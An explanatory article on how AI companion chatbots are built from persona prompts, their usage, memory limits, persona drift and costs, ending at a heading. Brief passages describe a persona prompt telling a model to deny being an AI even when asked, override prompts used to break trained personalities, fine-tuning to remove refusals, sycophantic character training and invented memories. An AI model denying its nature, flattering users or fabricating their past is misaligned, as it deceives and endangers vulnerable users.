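# AI Companion Chatbots: How They Are Built from Persona Prompts, and Their Emotional and Mental-Health Risks

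## What is a companion chatbot, and who uses one?

A companion chatbot is one that a company offers, or a person uses, mainly for an ongoing social or emotional relationship rather than for tasks. The chatbot takes the role of a friend, romantic partner, confidant or fictional character. Its replies are written by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Well-known products include Character.AI, Replika, Talkie, Chai and Pi.

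Researchers define companion chatbots differently, so their counts of users differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as chatbots that developers build to engage users emotionally, often in an intimate social role. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's online safety regulator, classes a chatbot as a companion if its maker sells it as a source of friendship, romance or relief from loneliness, and as an assistant if its maker sells it for schoolwork or organisation. Other surveys go only by how people use a chatbot, so they count anyone who turns to ChatGPT when lonely as a companion user.

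The products fall into three groups. On Character.AI, Talkie and Chai, users write most of the characters, and one person may chat with dozens of them, such as an anime villain, a strict teacher or an invented boyfriend. Replika gives each user a single companion, which the user names and keeps as a friend or partner, sometimes for years. Pi, from Inflection AI, has the same personality for every user. It is a warm and curious assistant that is meant to be good company, but it does not play other characters or a romantic partner on request.

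People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as companions. Some do so without planning to. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people formed a relationship with an assistant while using it for work. Assistants now share features such as memory and personalisation with companion chatbots, which makes the two even harder to tell apart. Much of the evidence on how chatbots affect people emotionally comes from ChatGPT, which has far more users than any companion product. Applying that evidence to Replika or Character.AI requires some caution, because OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to play someone's partner.

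### The model behind the character

The following example introduces a few common technical terms. Suppose a user types "I had a bad day at work" to Doyle, a chatbot character who is a ferry captain and likes bad jokes.

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which in English average roughly three quarters of a word. A common word such as "day" is usually one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. To reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

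Strictly, a base model is a language model that hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. It only continues text, so after "I had a bad day at work" it might produce "and then I missed the bus". Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples or feedback. After fine-tuning, the model might respond to the same sentence with "I'm sorry. What happened?" Developers of companion products also use "base model" loosely to mean whatever general model a product runs on, which has usually been fine-tuned already.

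To make the reply sound like a ferry captain, the developer uses the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it writes. The prompt includes the user's message and a persona prompt, which the user does not see during the chat. The persona prompt specifies which character the model should play and how. If it describes Doyle as a gruff captain who jokes when people are sad, the model may reply that a bad day ashore still beats a good day in the bilges. Unlike fine-tuning, which has lasting effects, the prompt does not change the model, so Doyle disappears when the description is removed.

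The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can use when it writes a reply. A window of 8,000 tokens holds about 6,000 words, which is enough for the persona prompt and a little under sixty exchanges between Doyle and the user, at 100 words each. Once the window is full, older messages drop out, along with facts such as the name of the user's boss, unless the product stores those facts and puts them back into the prompt. Many current models have far larger windows, but a year of daily conversation can exceed those too.

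### From ELIZA to Character.AI

People confided in chatbots long before language models could hold a conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, published ELIZA, a program that matched patterns in the user's sentences and rephrased them as questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people opened up to it. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, giving it the persona of a teenage girl and designing it to favour long, sympathetic conversations over quick answers. Replika followed in 2017; its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Character.AI opened its public beta in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and let anyone write a character. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational models at Google. According to the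 venture capital firm a16z, which led an early investment in the company, users created 2.7 million characters in five months of the beta. Pi and Talkie launched in 2023.

### Why people chat

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) describes a survey of 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Bengio and colleagues base their account of users' motives on this survey. The most common reasons for first being interested were curiosity about the technology (31% of answers) and entertainment (26%), while companionship made up 12%. The most common reasons for continuing were entertainment (24%) and curiosity (21%), while companionship made up 10%.

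Those figures probably understate how many people came for company. The study's text describes the 12% as a share of participants, but the exact figure, 12.24%, does not correspond to a whole number of people out of 404, and the chart plots shares of all answers. Respondents seem to have been free to choose several reasons, so the share of people who chose companionship would be higher. Motives also shift over time. Liu and colleagues sorted the respondents into seven groups. In the largest, people with low loneliness and strong social networks, curiosity was the main reason to start and emotional support was the main reason to continue.

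People's stated reasons for using companion chatbots may not match how they use them. Stanford researchers collected donated chat logs from Character.AI users, fewer than 12% of whom named companionship as their main reason for using it. Yet more than 80% of the conversations involved seeking emotional or social support, according to Shimabukuro (2026), a review written with the help of an AI model. People who donate their logs may not be typical users, and "support" is a broad category, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that surveys of motives alone will miss some emotional use.

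The 404 respondents came from an online research panel. Most were American and about 60% were men. Their favourite product was My AI, a general chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat (32%), followed by Character.AI (30%) and Replika (23%), so nearly a third of these "companion users" preferred something close to an assistant. Some 78% reported a typical session of half an hour or less, and about 1% reported more than four hours. These figures are hard to reconcile with the average of two hours a day that a16z gave for Character.AI's beta. People may have several sessions in a day, but a16z was also announcing an investment and had an incentive to choose a flattering average.

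### How many people use them

Replika reported more than 30 million registered users by August 2024, and Character.AI reported more than 20 million users in March of that year. These totals are a poor measure of regular use. For example, someone who opened Replika once in 2019 and never returned may still be a registered user.

Independent surveys give a better idea. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,119 American adults. Pew also surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports which products those teenagers use, and Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers what they use them for. Herbert and colleagues surveyed 1,950 Australian children, drawn from a commercial panel with quotas rather than at random. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions*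 (2026) covers American adults who use the internet. The newest survey, by Gallup, covers more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on it.

| Survey | People | Use of a companion product | Use of any chatbot for company or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | 3% (Character.AI) | 4% for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice |
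| Elon University | US adults online, May 2026 | about 2% (Character.AI) | 27% for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement |
| Faverio and Sidoti; Pew Research Center | US ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | 9% (Character.AI) | 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australian ages 10–17, early 2026 | 8% (any companion) | about 39% have used an assistant for personal or social reasons |
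| Gault, on Gallup | ages 15–22 in 16 countries, 2026 | no figure | 33% as a companion |

(The 2% and the 39% each multiply two published percentages.)

Only a minority of people in each of these surveys use dedicated companion products, though 3% of American adults is still roughly eight million people. The figures in the last column vary much more, mostly because the questions differed. Elon University's 27% includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months, as about two thirds of the group had. Only about a fifth of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or about 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's 4% for companionship. The Australian 39% is broad for a different reason, since it includes children who asked ChatGPT about their physical health.

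General assistants dominate even among the people Elon University calls companion users, of whom 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. In the same group, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had named it, which is setup that a companion product would do for them.

Most of these numbers measure whether people have ever used a chatbot, and regular use is much lower. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, reports that 77% of teenagers have ever used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly. The survey does not separate companions from other chatbots. In Australia, 20% of the children who had used a companion or another chatbot were using one daily.

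The highest figure comes from Britain, where Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion at some point. About half of those, or two in five of the whole age group, were regular users. Autonomy probably defined a companion very broadly, since Gallup's figure for similar ages is 33%, even though it includes anyone who had ever used AI as a companion. Calling an AI a companion also doesn't show how much the relationship matters to the person. In Gallup's survey, almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries a middling rating was the most common.

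Some surveys of children may undercount companion use. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents, and they warn that a child who hides a companion from a parent may also leave it out of a questionnaire. The American figure for Character.AI may now be too high, because Pew's fieldwork ended in early October 2025, a few weeks before the company announced that it would close open-ended chat to under-18s.

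Adult use falls steeply with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 7% of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, compared with 1% and 2% of adults 65 and over. Among American teenagers, Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of those in households with incomes below $75,000 used Character.AI, compared with 7% in higher-income households. ChatGPT use was more common in the higher-income households. In the Australian survey, children with a disability were more likely than other children to use companions, and use was particularly high among children with a diagnosed mental health condition. Teenagers who were not heterosexual also used companions more than their peers.

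## How does a written description become a character that talks?

Doyle, the joking ferry captain, starts as a form with a few text boxes, and filling it in takes no programming skills. The finished form is a character card, a persona prompt split into fields such as name, description, greeting and example dialogue. The card below uses the fields in *Character Design*, part of the manual for SillyTavern, a free program that hobbyists use to chat with characters on a model of their choice.

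| Field | What the creator writes |
|---|---|
| Name | Doyle |
| Description | Doyle is 61 and has run the island ferry for thirty years. He is gruff, notices when passengers are unhappy, and tells bad jokes when he doesn't know what to say. He hates the new ticket machine. |
| Personality | Gruff, patient, kind underneath |
| Scenario | It is the last crossing of the day, and the user is the only passenger. |
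| Greeting | Doyle nods at the empty deck. "Full house tonight. Sit anywhere you like." |
| Example dialogue | A passenger complains about the rain. Doyle answers, "The sea was wet already. It hardly notices." |

On a real card, the creator writes the example dialogue as a script, with the speaker's name before each line. Examples help because a manner of speaking is easier to show than to describe. The SillyTavern manual recommends a long greeting, because a character that opens with a short message is more likely to keep giving short replies.

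Some products use fewer fields. A character on Chai consists of a name, a persona and an example conversation, according to Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who submit models to Chai. Users had made about five million characters this way when Chai wrote the guide.

### One reply, step by step

Suppose a user called Sam has been chatting with Doyle for a few weeks and now types "I had a bad day at work". The model doesn't change between replies, so the product's software has to supply everything relevant each time. It joins the following pieces into one text, in this order.

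| Part | Text in this example |
|---|---|
| Platform rules | Write Doyle's next reply in this fictional conversation. Never write Sam's lines. Keep the content suitable for all ages. |
| Card | Doyle is 61 and has run the island ferry for thirty years. (The rest of the description, the personality and the scenario follow.) |
| Example dialogue | The exchange about the rain |
| Stored memories | Sam's boss is Priya. Sam is learning the accordion. |
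| User's profile | Sam is 34 and works at a garden centre. |
| Recent chat | The latest messages, each with the speaker's name in front, ending with "I had a bad day at work" |
| Cue | Doyle's name, followed by a colon |

The model then continues the text. Because the text ends with Doyle's name and a colon, the most likely continuation is something Doyle would say, such as "Priya again, is it? Sit down. This boat has only sunk the once." If the model also writes Sam's next line, the software removes it.

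Most commercial services check the reply before showing it, typically with a smaller model that scores the text for sexual content, self-harm and other subjects the platform restricts. If the score is too high, the service withholds the reply or generates another. Otherwise Sam sees the reply, and the software adds it to the chat history. When Sam answers, the software rebuilds the whole prompt to include the new messages.

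Character.AI works in much the same way. In *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese version of a company engineering post, Groeneveld writes that a prompt may include the characters involved, pinned memories, the user's persona, the entire conversation and any experiments the company is running. Character.AI was building billions of these prompts a day.

The company has also released some of the software. The sample template on its download page, PyPI's *Prompt Poet*, opens with a rule that the character is "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans". It then adds the user's message and ends with the character's name and a colon. Developers can make parts of the template conditional, for example by including an instruction to keep answers short only if the user is speaking instead of typing.

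Processing the whole history for every message would be expensive. ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*, an account of a talk by a Character.AI engineer, reports that the company saves its earlier computations and reuses about 95% of them for each new message. A bug once left out the users' messages, so the model continued a transcript in which only the character spoke. The replies were coherent enough to pass automated tests, and engineers took three months to find the bug. A model can evidently produce plausible character dialogue without much of what the user has said.

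### Why a description is enough

A base model learns to continue text by training on data that includes many novels, scripts and interviews, in which people mostly keep talking the way they have so far. If a text describes a gruff captain and gives two of his jokes, a third gruff joke is a likely continuation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that this ability to "carry on in the same vein" explains how chatbots take on characters.

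They suggest describing a chatbot as something that role-plays. One can then say that Doyle is worried about Sam, as a character in a play is worried, without claiming that the model has worries. But they think the model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied a part in advance. It has only the text so far, and many different Doyles fit that text. He might have a daughter in Galway or might never have married, and neither is decided until the conversation turns to family.

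Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start, but a chatbot told to think of one doesn't, unless the product lets it write hidden notes. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

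Much of a companion character's life therefore doesn't exist until a user asks about it. If Sam asks about Doyle's wedding, the model will probably invent one, and it may invent a different one next month. The conversation can also override the card. As the chat grows, the original description becomes a smaller part of the text, and users can steer the character into a role its creator never intended, sometimes without meaning to. Shanahan and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 claimed to be in love with a user. Rejected lovers are common in fiction, so when a conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the model is likely to take on that role.

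Shanahan and colleagues describe the model's behaviour and take no position on whether anything inside it corresponds to a character. They focus on base models, but most products use models trained further as assistants, which have their own default manner. Without a card, such a model might respond to Sam's bad day with sympathy and five tips for managing stress, so the prompt has to steer it away from that.

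Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used a prompt of this kind in their experiments for *Persistent Personas?*. It tells the model to speak from the character's perspective, using the character's vocabulary and beliefs, and not to reveal that it is an AI even if the user asks directly. Such an instruction makes a character more convincing, but it is dangerous when a user is in crisis and needs the model to step out of the role.

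*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument that the default "assistant" is itself a fictional character, which developers have only partly specified, so the model fills the gaps from its training data. On this view, a card replaces one character with another. The assistant has an advantage over Doyle because developers have trained the model extensively to play it, whereas Doyle is described in only a few hundred words.

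### Training a personality into the model

A developer can give a character the same advantage by training the personality into the model. Large AI companies do this with their assistants and call it character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They applied it to three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and trained 11 personalities, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

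For each personality, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. One for the humorous model begins "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model then answered a set of questions while following these statements, and the small model answered the same questions without them. Training moved the small model towards the larger model's answers and away from its own. Finally, the small model wrote descriptions of its own character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

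They then tried to break the personalities using 500 prompts with added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. Models that got their personality only from a prompt often went back to answering like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly kept their personalities. An AI judge also found the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted models' in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma.

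The coherence results may overstate the benefit of training, because the judge was the same model that wrote the example answers and may have given higher scores to text like its own. The models tested were also small, with fewer than 10 billion parameters each, and a larger model may hold a prompted character better. The finding that prompted characters break easily seems more reliable, but it comes from deliberate attempts to break them, and most companion users want to keep the character intact.

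Lambert (2025), a co-author of the work, discusses it in *Opening the black box of character training*. Lambert considers it easy to train a personality into a model but hard to choose examples that produce the personality the developer intended. Lambert also says companies already use these techniques to make models that are "seductive and sycophantic".

The best method for a companion product depends mainly on how many characters it has. Pi has one personality for everyone, so training is practical. Character.AI has more than 200 million user-made characters, according to ZenML, and could not train a model for each one. Companies can also combine the methods by training one model to follow any card more closely, as Meta has done for its AI characters, and putting each character's details in its card.

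### What fits in 8,000 tokens

The card, the memories and the conversation all share the context window. Storychat, a character-chat service, gives free users a window of 8,000 tokens and paying users 16,000 to 64,000. For Doyle, the software might divide the 8,000 tokens as follows.

| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Platform rules | 200 |
| Card | 800 |
| Example dialogue | 600 |
| Stored memories | 400 |
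| User's profile | 100 |
| Space for the reply | 300 |
| Recent chat | 5,600 |
| Total | 8,000 |

If Sam's message and Doyle's answer together take 140 tokens, or about 105 words, the recent chat holds 5,600 ÷ 140 = 40 exchanges, which Sam could fill in a single evening. When the 41st exchange arrives, the oldest drops out. Without the setup, the window would hold 57 exchanges, so the setup takes up the space of 17. If the creator doubles the length of the card, the window has room for about six fewer exchanges.

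The trade-off is much harsher in a small window. In SillyTavern's example, a 1,000-token card on a model with a 2,048-token limit leaves room for about three exchanges if the replies are long. Chai's guide assumed a default window of 512 tokens and let the persona take up to half of it.

The software controls what gets dropped first. SillyTavern always sends the name, description, personality and scenario, but it removes the example dialogue once the chat needs the space. Removing Doyle's examples would make room for four more exchanges. The greeting disappears along with the other old messages. Chai also removes examples before it shortens the persona. If a persona is too long, Chai cuts the end, so it helps to put the most important facts first.

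Character.AI's software also keeps the character's instructions when it removes old messages. In a worked example on PyPI with an 80-token limit, it removes the opening greetings but keeps the instructions. The software removes old messages in blocks, which deletes more than necessary but lets the company reuse its saved computations for longer. A character may therefore lose several exchanges at once.

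So Doyle may forget by tomorrow what Sam told him tonight, but he will still hate the ticket machine in a year because that is on his card.

### Repairs for forgetting

The simplest fix is a larger context window. Storychat lets users choose a window of up to a million tokens, but a larger one uses up their allowance faster. Most products also try to make better use of the space they have.

Many companion chatbots summarize old messages that are about to drop out of the context window. A model might condense 40 exchanges into a paragraph of 200 tokens. The paragraph may record that Sam quarrelled with Priya but omit the joke that ended the quarrel. If the model gets something wrong, later summaries may repeat the mistake.

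Retrieval keeps old material outside the prompt and brings back whatever seems relevant. *Memories for Virtual AI Characters* (Landwehr, Varis Doggett and Weber, 2023) describes an early system that turns raw text into short memories, searches them when the character has to respond, and adds the matches to the prompt. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, combines automatic summaries with a searchable memory bank. Its developers say that a player's choices become meaningless if the game loses them after a few thousand tokens. Retrieval can fail when the user is vague. If Sam writes "guess who was at it again", the search may not find anything about Priya.

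Users can also choose what to keep in a character's memory. In May 2026 Character.AI introduced a tool for pinning important messages, an automatic but editable list of facts about each character, and a display of what is filling the memory. Kim (2026), in *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny*, reports that paying subscribers get twice as many pins. An earlier feature let users write down key information themselves, but Blockchain News' *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* notes that this did not guarantee perfect recall.

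For large fictional worlds, creators use a lorebook, a collection of short entries about people, places and events. NovelAI's *Lorebook* describes how the software adds an entry to the prompt when its subject comes up in the story. If Sam mentions the lighthouse, the software can insert the lighthouse's history and leave out the entry on the harbour master. Character.AI began testing its own version in 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Character.ai*, a profile of the company.

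Lorebooks have to be highly selective. On Xoul AI, another character-chat service, a chat can draw on 750 entries of up to 1,500 characters each, but the software inserts only three per reply. Three full entries would come to roughly 1,100 tokens, nearly three times what Doyle's budget allows for memories.

### Invented memories and repetition

These repairs don't prevent a character from making things up. Suppose Sam asks, "Remember what I told you about my brother?" after that message has dropped out of the prompt. Nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing. A warm old friend would normally say yes, so the model is likely to say yes and then invent the details. Users may find this more upsetting than an invented wedding, because the false memory is about their own life.

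The model can also make up details in place of facts given in the prompt. A developer writing on DEV Community found this when testing characters whose prompts listed specific memories in a separate section. The developer deleted those sections and worked the facts into the way each character talks. This is only one person's experience, but it fits the role-play account, in which the model continues writing in a character's voice and has no separate step for checking facts.

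Repetition has a similar cause. If Doyle's last five replies began with a sigh and ended with a joke about the ticket machine, the model has a clear pattern to continue, and each new reply strengthens it. Software can lower the probability of recently used words, and users can edit or regenerate a reply before a pattern forms. Summaries also help because they keep the events of a conversation but drop its wording.

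### Drifting out of character

Over a long conversation, a character can also gradually lose its personality, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) measured it in 1,200 conversations. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, the same four models rated how strongly the latest messages showed ADHD symptoms, on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

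Without any correction for the drift, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers also tested several corrections, which they inserted into the prompt during the conversation. The friend didn't see them.

| Correction | Average score, start to end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | about 27 to 11 | 22–27% |
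| Full persona sent again | about 26 to 13 | 35–38% |
| New instruction about the specific behaviour that had drifted | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after the eighth turn, when the corrections began. By then the uncorrected conversations had already lost roughly 8 of the 20 points they would eventually lose. In the most effective correction, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with the start of the conversation and wrote a few sentences on what to change. A companion product could do something similar, but the extra monitoring would cost money.

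Some of the measured decline may not be drift. A real student might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation moved on from lessons, and the friend's later messages did not restate the persona. A student's inattention is also an unusual trait to test. Doyle's jokes might last longer, since the chat history keeps providing examples of them.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the same tendency with fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*. They tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds, and the characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined. Even the longest conversations fitted comfortably inside the context window, so the models still had the whole persona prompt and a larger window would not have helped. One plausible explanation is that the description has less influence as the conversation grows.

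The characters became more like the default assistant. By the end, software that looks for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer patterns separating the characters' answers from those of the same model without a persona. Larger models drifted less, and characters drifted less when the user interviewed them than when the user asked for recipes or travel plans. Most companion chat is closer to an interview, so companion characters may drift less than, for example, a tutor that plays a historical figure. At the start, models playing a character were more willing than the default assistant to answer harmful requests, but this difference shrank as the character faded.

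An assistant can drift out of its own role too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found that drift was common but varied greatly between models, from none to 0.83 points on a scale of 0 to 3. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a pattern of internal activity that indicates how closely a model is keeping to its assistant role. The three open-weight models it tested stayed in role during coding conversations and drifted most often in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy. Confiding in a general assistant resembles therapy, so people who do it may see less of the manner its developers trained into it than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet.

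## Whose models do the products run on, and what does it take to start one?

A character card describes how a character should behave, but a language model writes every reply. A company can train that model from scratch, adapt an open-weight model, or rent another company's model and pay for the text it sends and receives. This choice largely determines how much money a founder needs, what each reply costs and who can change the product's behaviour.

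### Training a model from scratch

A developer training from scratch first builds a base model in the strict sense, by running trillions of tokens through a model and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips called GPUs, running for weeks or months. Fine-tuning the model on conversations afterwards costs far less.

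Character.AI took this route. When Shazeer and De Freitas founded it in 2021, outsiders had access to few models that could hold a good conversation. The company's Kaiju models had 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters, and its engineers designed them to chat quickly and cheaply rather than to do well on academic tests.

The company also looked for ways to make training cheaper. In distillation, a small model learns to copy the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. If Doyle says "This boat has only sunk the", the teacher might give most of the probability to "once" and a little to "twice", and the small model learns from both. A model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so storing every probability for every position takes a lot of space. Character.AI stored only a sample of them, according to technology news on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency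 exchange.

Inflection AI had far more money. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and trained a series of models for Pi. By March 2024 Pi had about six million monthly users, but it was free, and Inflection had not found a way to make money from it. That month Microsoft hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection's new management turned to selling AI to businesses. It kept Pi running but limited how much people could chat for free.

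MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie, also trains its own models. According to its prospectus for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026, Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, together averaged about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. They brought in about $19 million over that period, a little over a third of the company's revenue, or roughly 10 cents per user per month. MiniMax's loss was much larger than its revenue, but it also sells video generation and rents its models to developers, so Talkie's revenue doesn't have to cover the cost of training alone.

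Character.AI had no second business of that kind. In August 2024 it licensed its technology to Google in a deal worth $2.7 billion, and Shazeer and De Freitas went back to work there. The company's statement, which Willison (2024) quotes, said that "many more pre-trained models are now available" and that it would make more use of them. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later told the *Financial Times* that the company had largely stopped competing with richer firms to build large models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*. (The $4 billion is in Australian dollars.)

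### Adapting an open-weight model

Perella's successor, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* that Character.AI now relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. The company fine-tunes these models for character chat, so it avoids the most expensive stage of training.

Chai worked this way from early on. It fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the volunteer research group EleutherAI released in 2021. Later it invited outside developers to submit their own fine-tuned models and measured which ones kept users chatting. Chai had more than 10 million users and about $40 million in annual revenue, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, a note for investors. That comes to about 33 cents per user per month, three times Talkie's figure, though an analyst's estimate is less reliable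 than a prospectus.

Sacra attributes Chai's position partly to its use of smaller models. A typical model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to write one token, so a 6-billion-parameter model needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of the largest Kaiju. But small models store less knowledge, and in tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues they fell out of character sooner. Sacra calls Chai's models "proprietary", but that word could also describe models built from open weights with changes the company keeps private.

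A hobbyist can fine-tune a model. A common shortcut keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, which for a small model takes a few hours on one rented GPU. The developer starts with whatever the model learned from its original training data, but can train it to stop refusing requests, as some adult services do.

### Renting a model by the message

A company that rents a model has no GPUs to run. Its software assembles the prompt, sends it to a provider such as OpenAI, and receives the reply. The provider charges for the tokens in both the prompt and the reply. The disadvantage, according to Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI*, is that the provider controls the price, speed, usage limits and content rules, and can change any of them overnight.

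That happened to Project December, a website that the game designer Jason Rohrer opened in 2020 using OpenAI's GPT-3. Users paid $5 for a limited amount of conversation with a character they described in a short text. In 2021 a newspaper reported that a man had used the site to simulate his dead fiancée, and many more people signed up. OpenAI asked Rohrer to add filters and monitoring, and cut off the site's access when he refused.

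The price of a reply from a rented model depends mostly on how much the model reads. Suppose Doyle runs on a model that costs 25 cents per million tokens read and $1 per million written, an ordinary price for a mid-sized open-weight model in 2025. When its 8,000-token window is full, with 300 tokens reserved for the reply, the model reads 7,700 tokens and writes about 70.

- Reading: 7,700 × $0.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.19 cents
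- Writing: 70 × $1 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.007 cents

One reply therefore costs about 0.2 cents, nearly all of it for rereading the card and the old messages. If Sam sends 100 messages a day, running Doyle costs about $6 a month.

### What a small team needs

A hobbyist who only wants to talk to Doyle needs a free program such as SillyTavern, an open-weight model and a gaming computer. Making Doyle available to the public takes a little more.

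| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Model | Nothing to download; about 0.2 cents a reply to rent, as above |
| Server and web address | $10 to $20 a month |
| App store accounts | $99 a year for Apple, $25 once for Google |
| Taking payments | About 3% plus 30 cents on a card payment; 15% to 30% through an app store |
| Filter for harmful text | Nothing for OpenAI's moderation service or an open-weight filter |

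With 100 users who each send 20 messages a day, the service would generate 60,000 replies a month at a cost of about $120. One person could pay that from a salary or cover it with a dozen subscribers at $10 a month.

In the United States, a developer needs no regulatory approval, inspection or licence to launch a companion chatbot, though some laws, including California's, put duties on companion services. The developer doesn't have to show that a psychologist has read the persona prompts, that anyone has tested what Doyle writes to a suicidal user, or that the users are adults. App stores ask about an app's content and give it an age rating, but the rating doesn't verify a user's age.

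A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device, which can require evidence and Food and Drug Administration clearance. The same chatbot sold as a friend generally avoids that process, even if depressed people use it in the same way.

### Making each reply cheaper

A fifth of a cent per reply hardly matters with a few hundred users. Character.AI handles over a billion queries a day, according to DigitalOcean (2026), a cloud company that runs some of its models. At the price worked out for Doyle, those queries would cost $2 million a day, so large services have put a lot of engineering into making replies cheaper.

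Much of that work concerns the attention cache. Before a model writes a token, it weighs all the earlier tokens in the window, a step called attention. The cache uses the GPU's memory to store two lists of numbers for each earlier token, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The cache's size limits how many conversations one machine can handle at once.

A model has many layers, and each layer has many attention heads, which pick up different connections in the text. One head might link "she" to Priya, for example. In the original design, every head has its own lists. For a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 128 numbers per list (the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters), the cache for Doyle's 8,000 tokens would take up

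2 lists × 80 layers × 64 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes × 8,000 tokens ≈ 21 gigabytes.

Engineers can shrink it by letting heads share their lists, and by storing each number in one byte (8 bits) instead of two.

| Design | Cache per conversation | Conversations in 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Each head has its own lists, 16-bit numbers | 21 GB | 4 |
| Eight heads share, 16-bit numbers | 2.6 GB | 38 |
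| All 64 heads share, 16-bit numbers | 0.33 GB | 305 |
| All 64 heads share, 8-bit numbers | 0.16 GB | 610 |

Llama 3 shares lists among eight heads. Character.AI had all the heads in a layer share the same lists, a method Shazeer proposed in 2019 while at Google. The company also limited most layers to roughly the last thousand tokens. Both changes can make a model worse at picking up details from earlier in the chat.

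Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits also lets it fit on fewer GPUs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 70 at 8 bits. Rounding the parameters after training can make the replies worse, so Character.AI trained its models with 8-bit numbers from the start. In June 2024 the company reported that it had cut its serving costs by a factor of 33 since late 2022.

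The last big saving comes from keeping the cache between messages, which lets Character.AI reuse about 95% of its earlier work. Providers that rent out models often pass on part of this saving by charging about a tenth of the normal price for tokens they have already processed. If 95% of Doyle's prompt qualifies, the $6 monthly bill falls to about $1. The discount applies only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so a product that rewrites its memories before every reply loses much of it.

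### Why scale didn't save Character.AI

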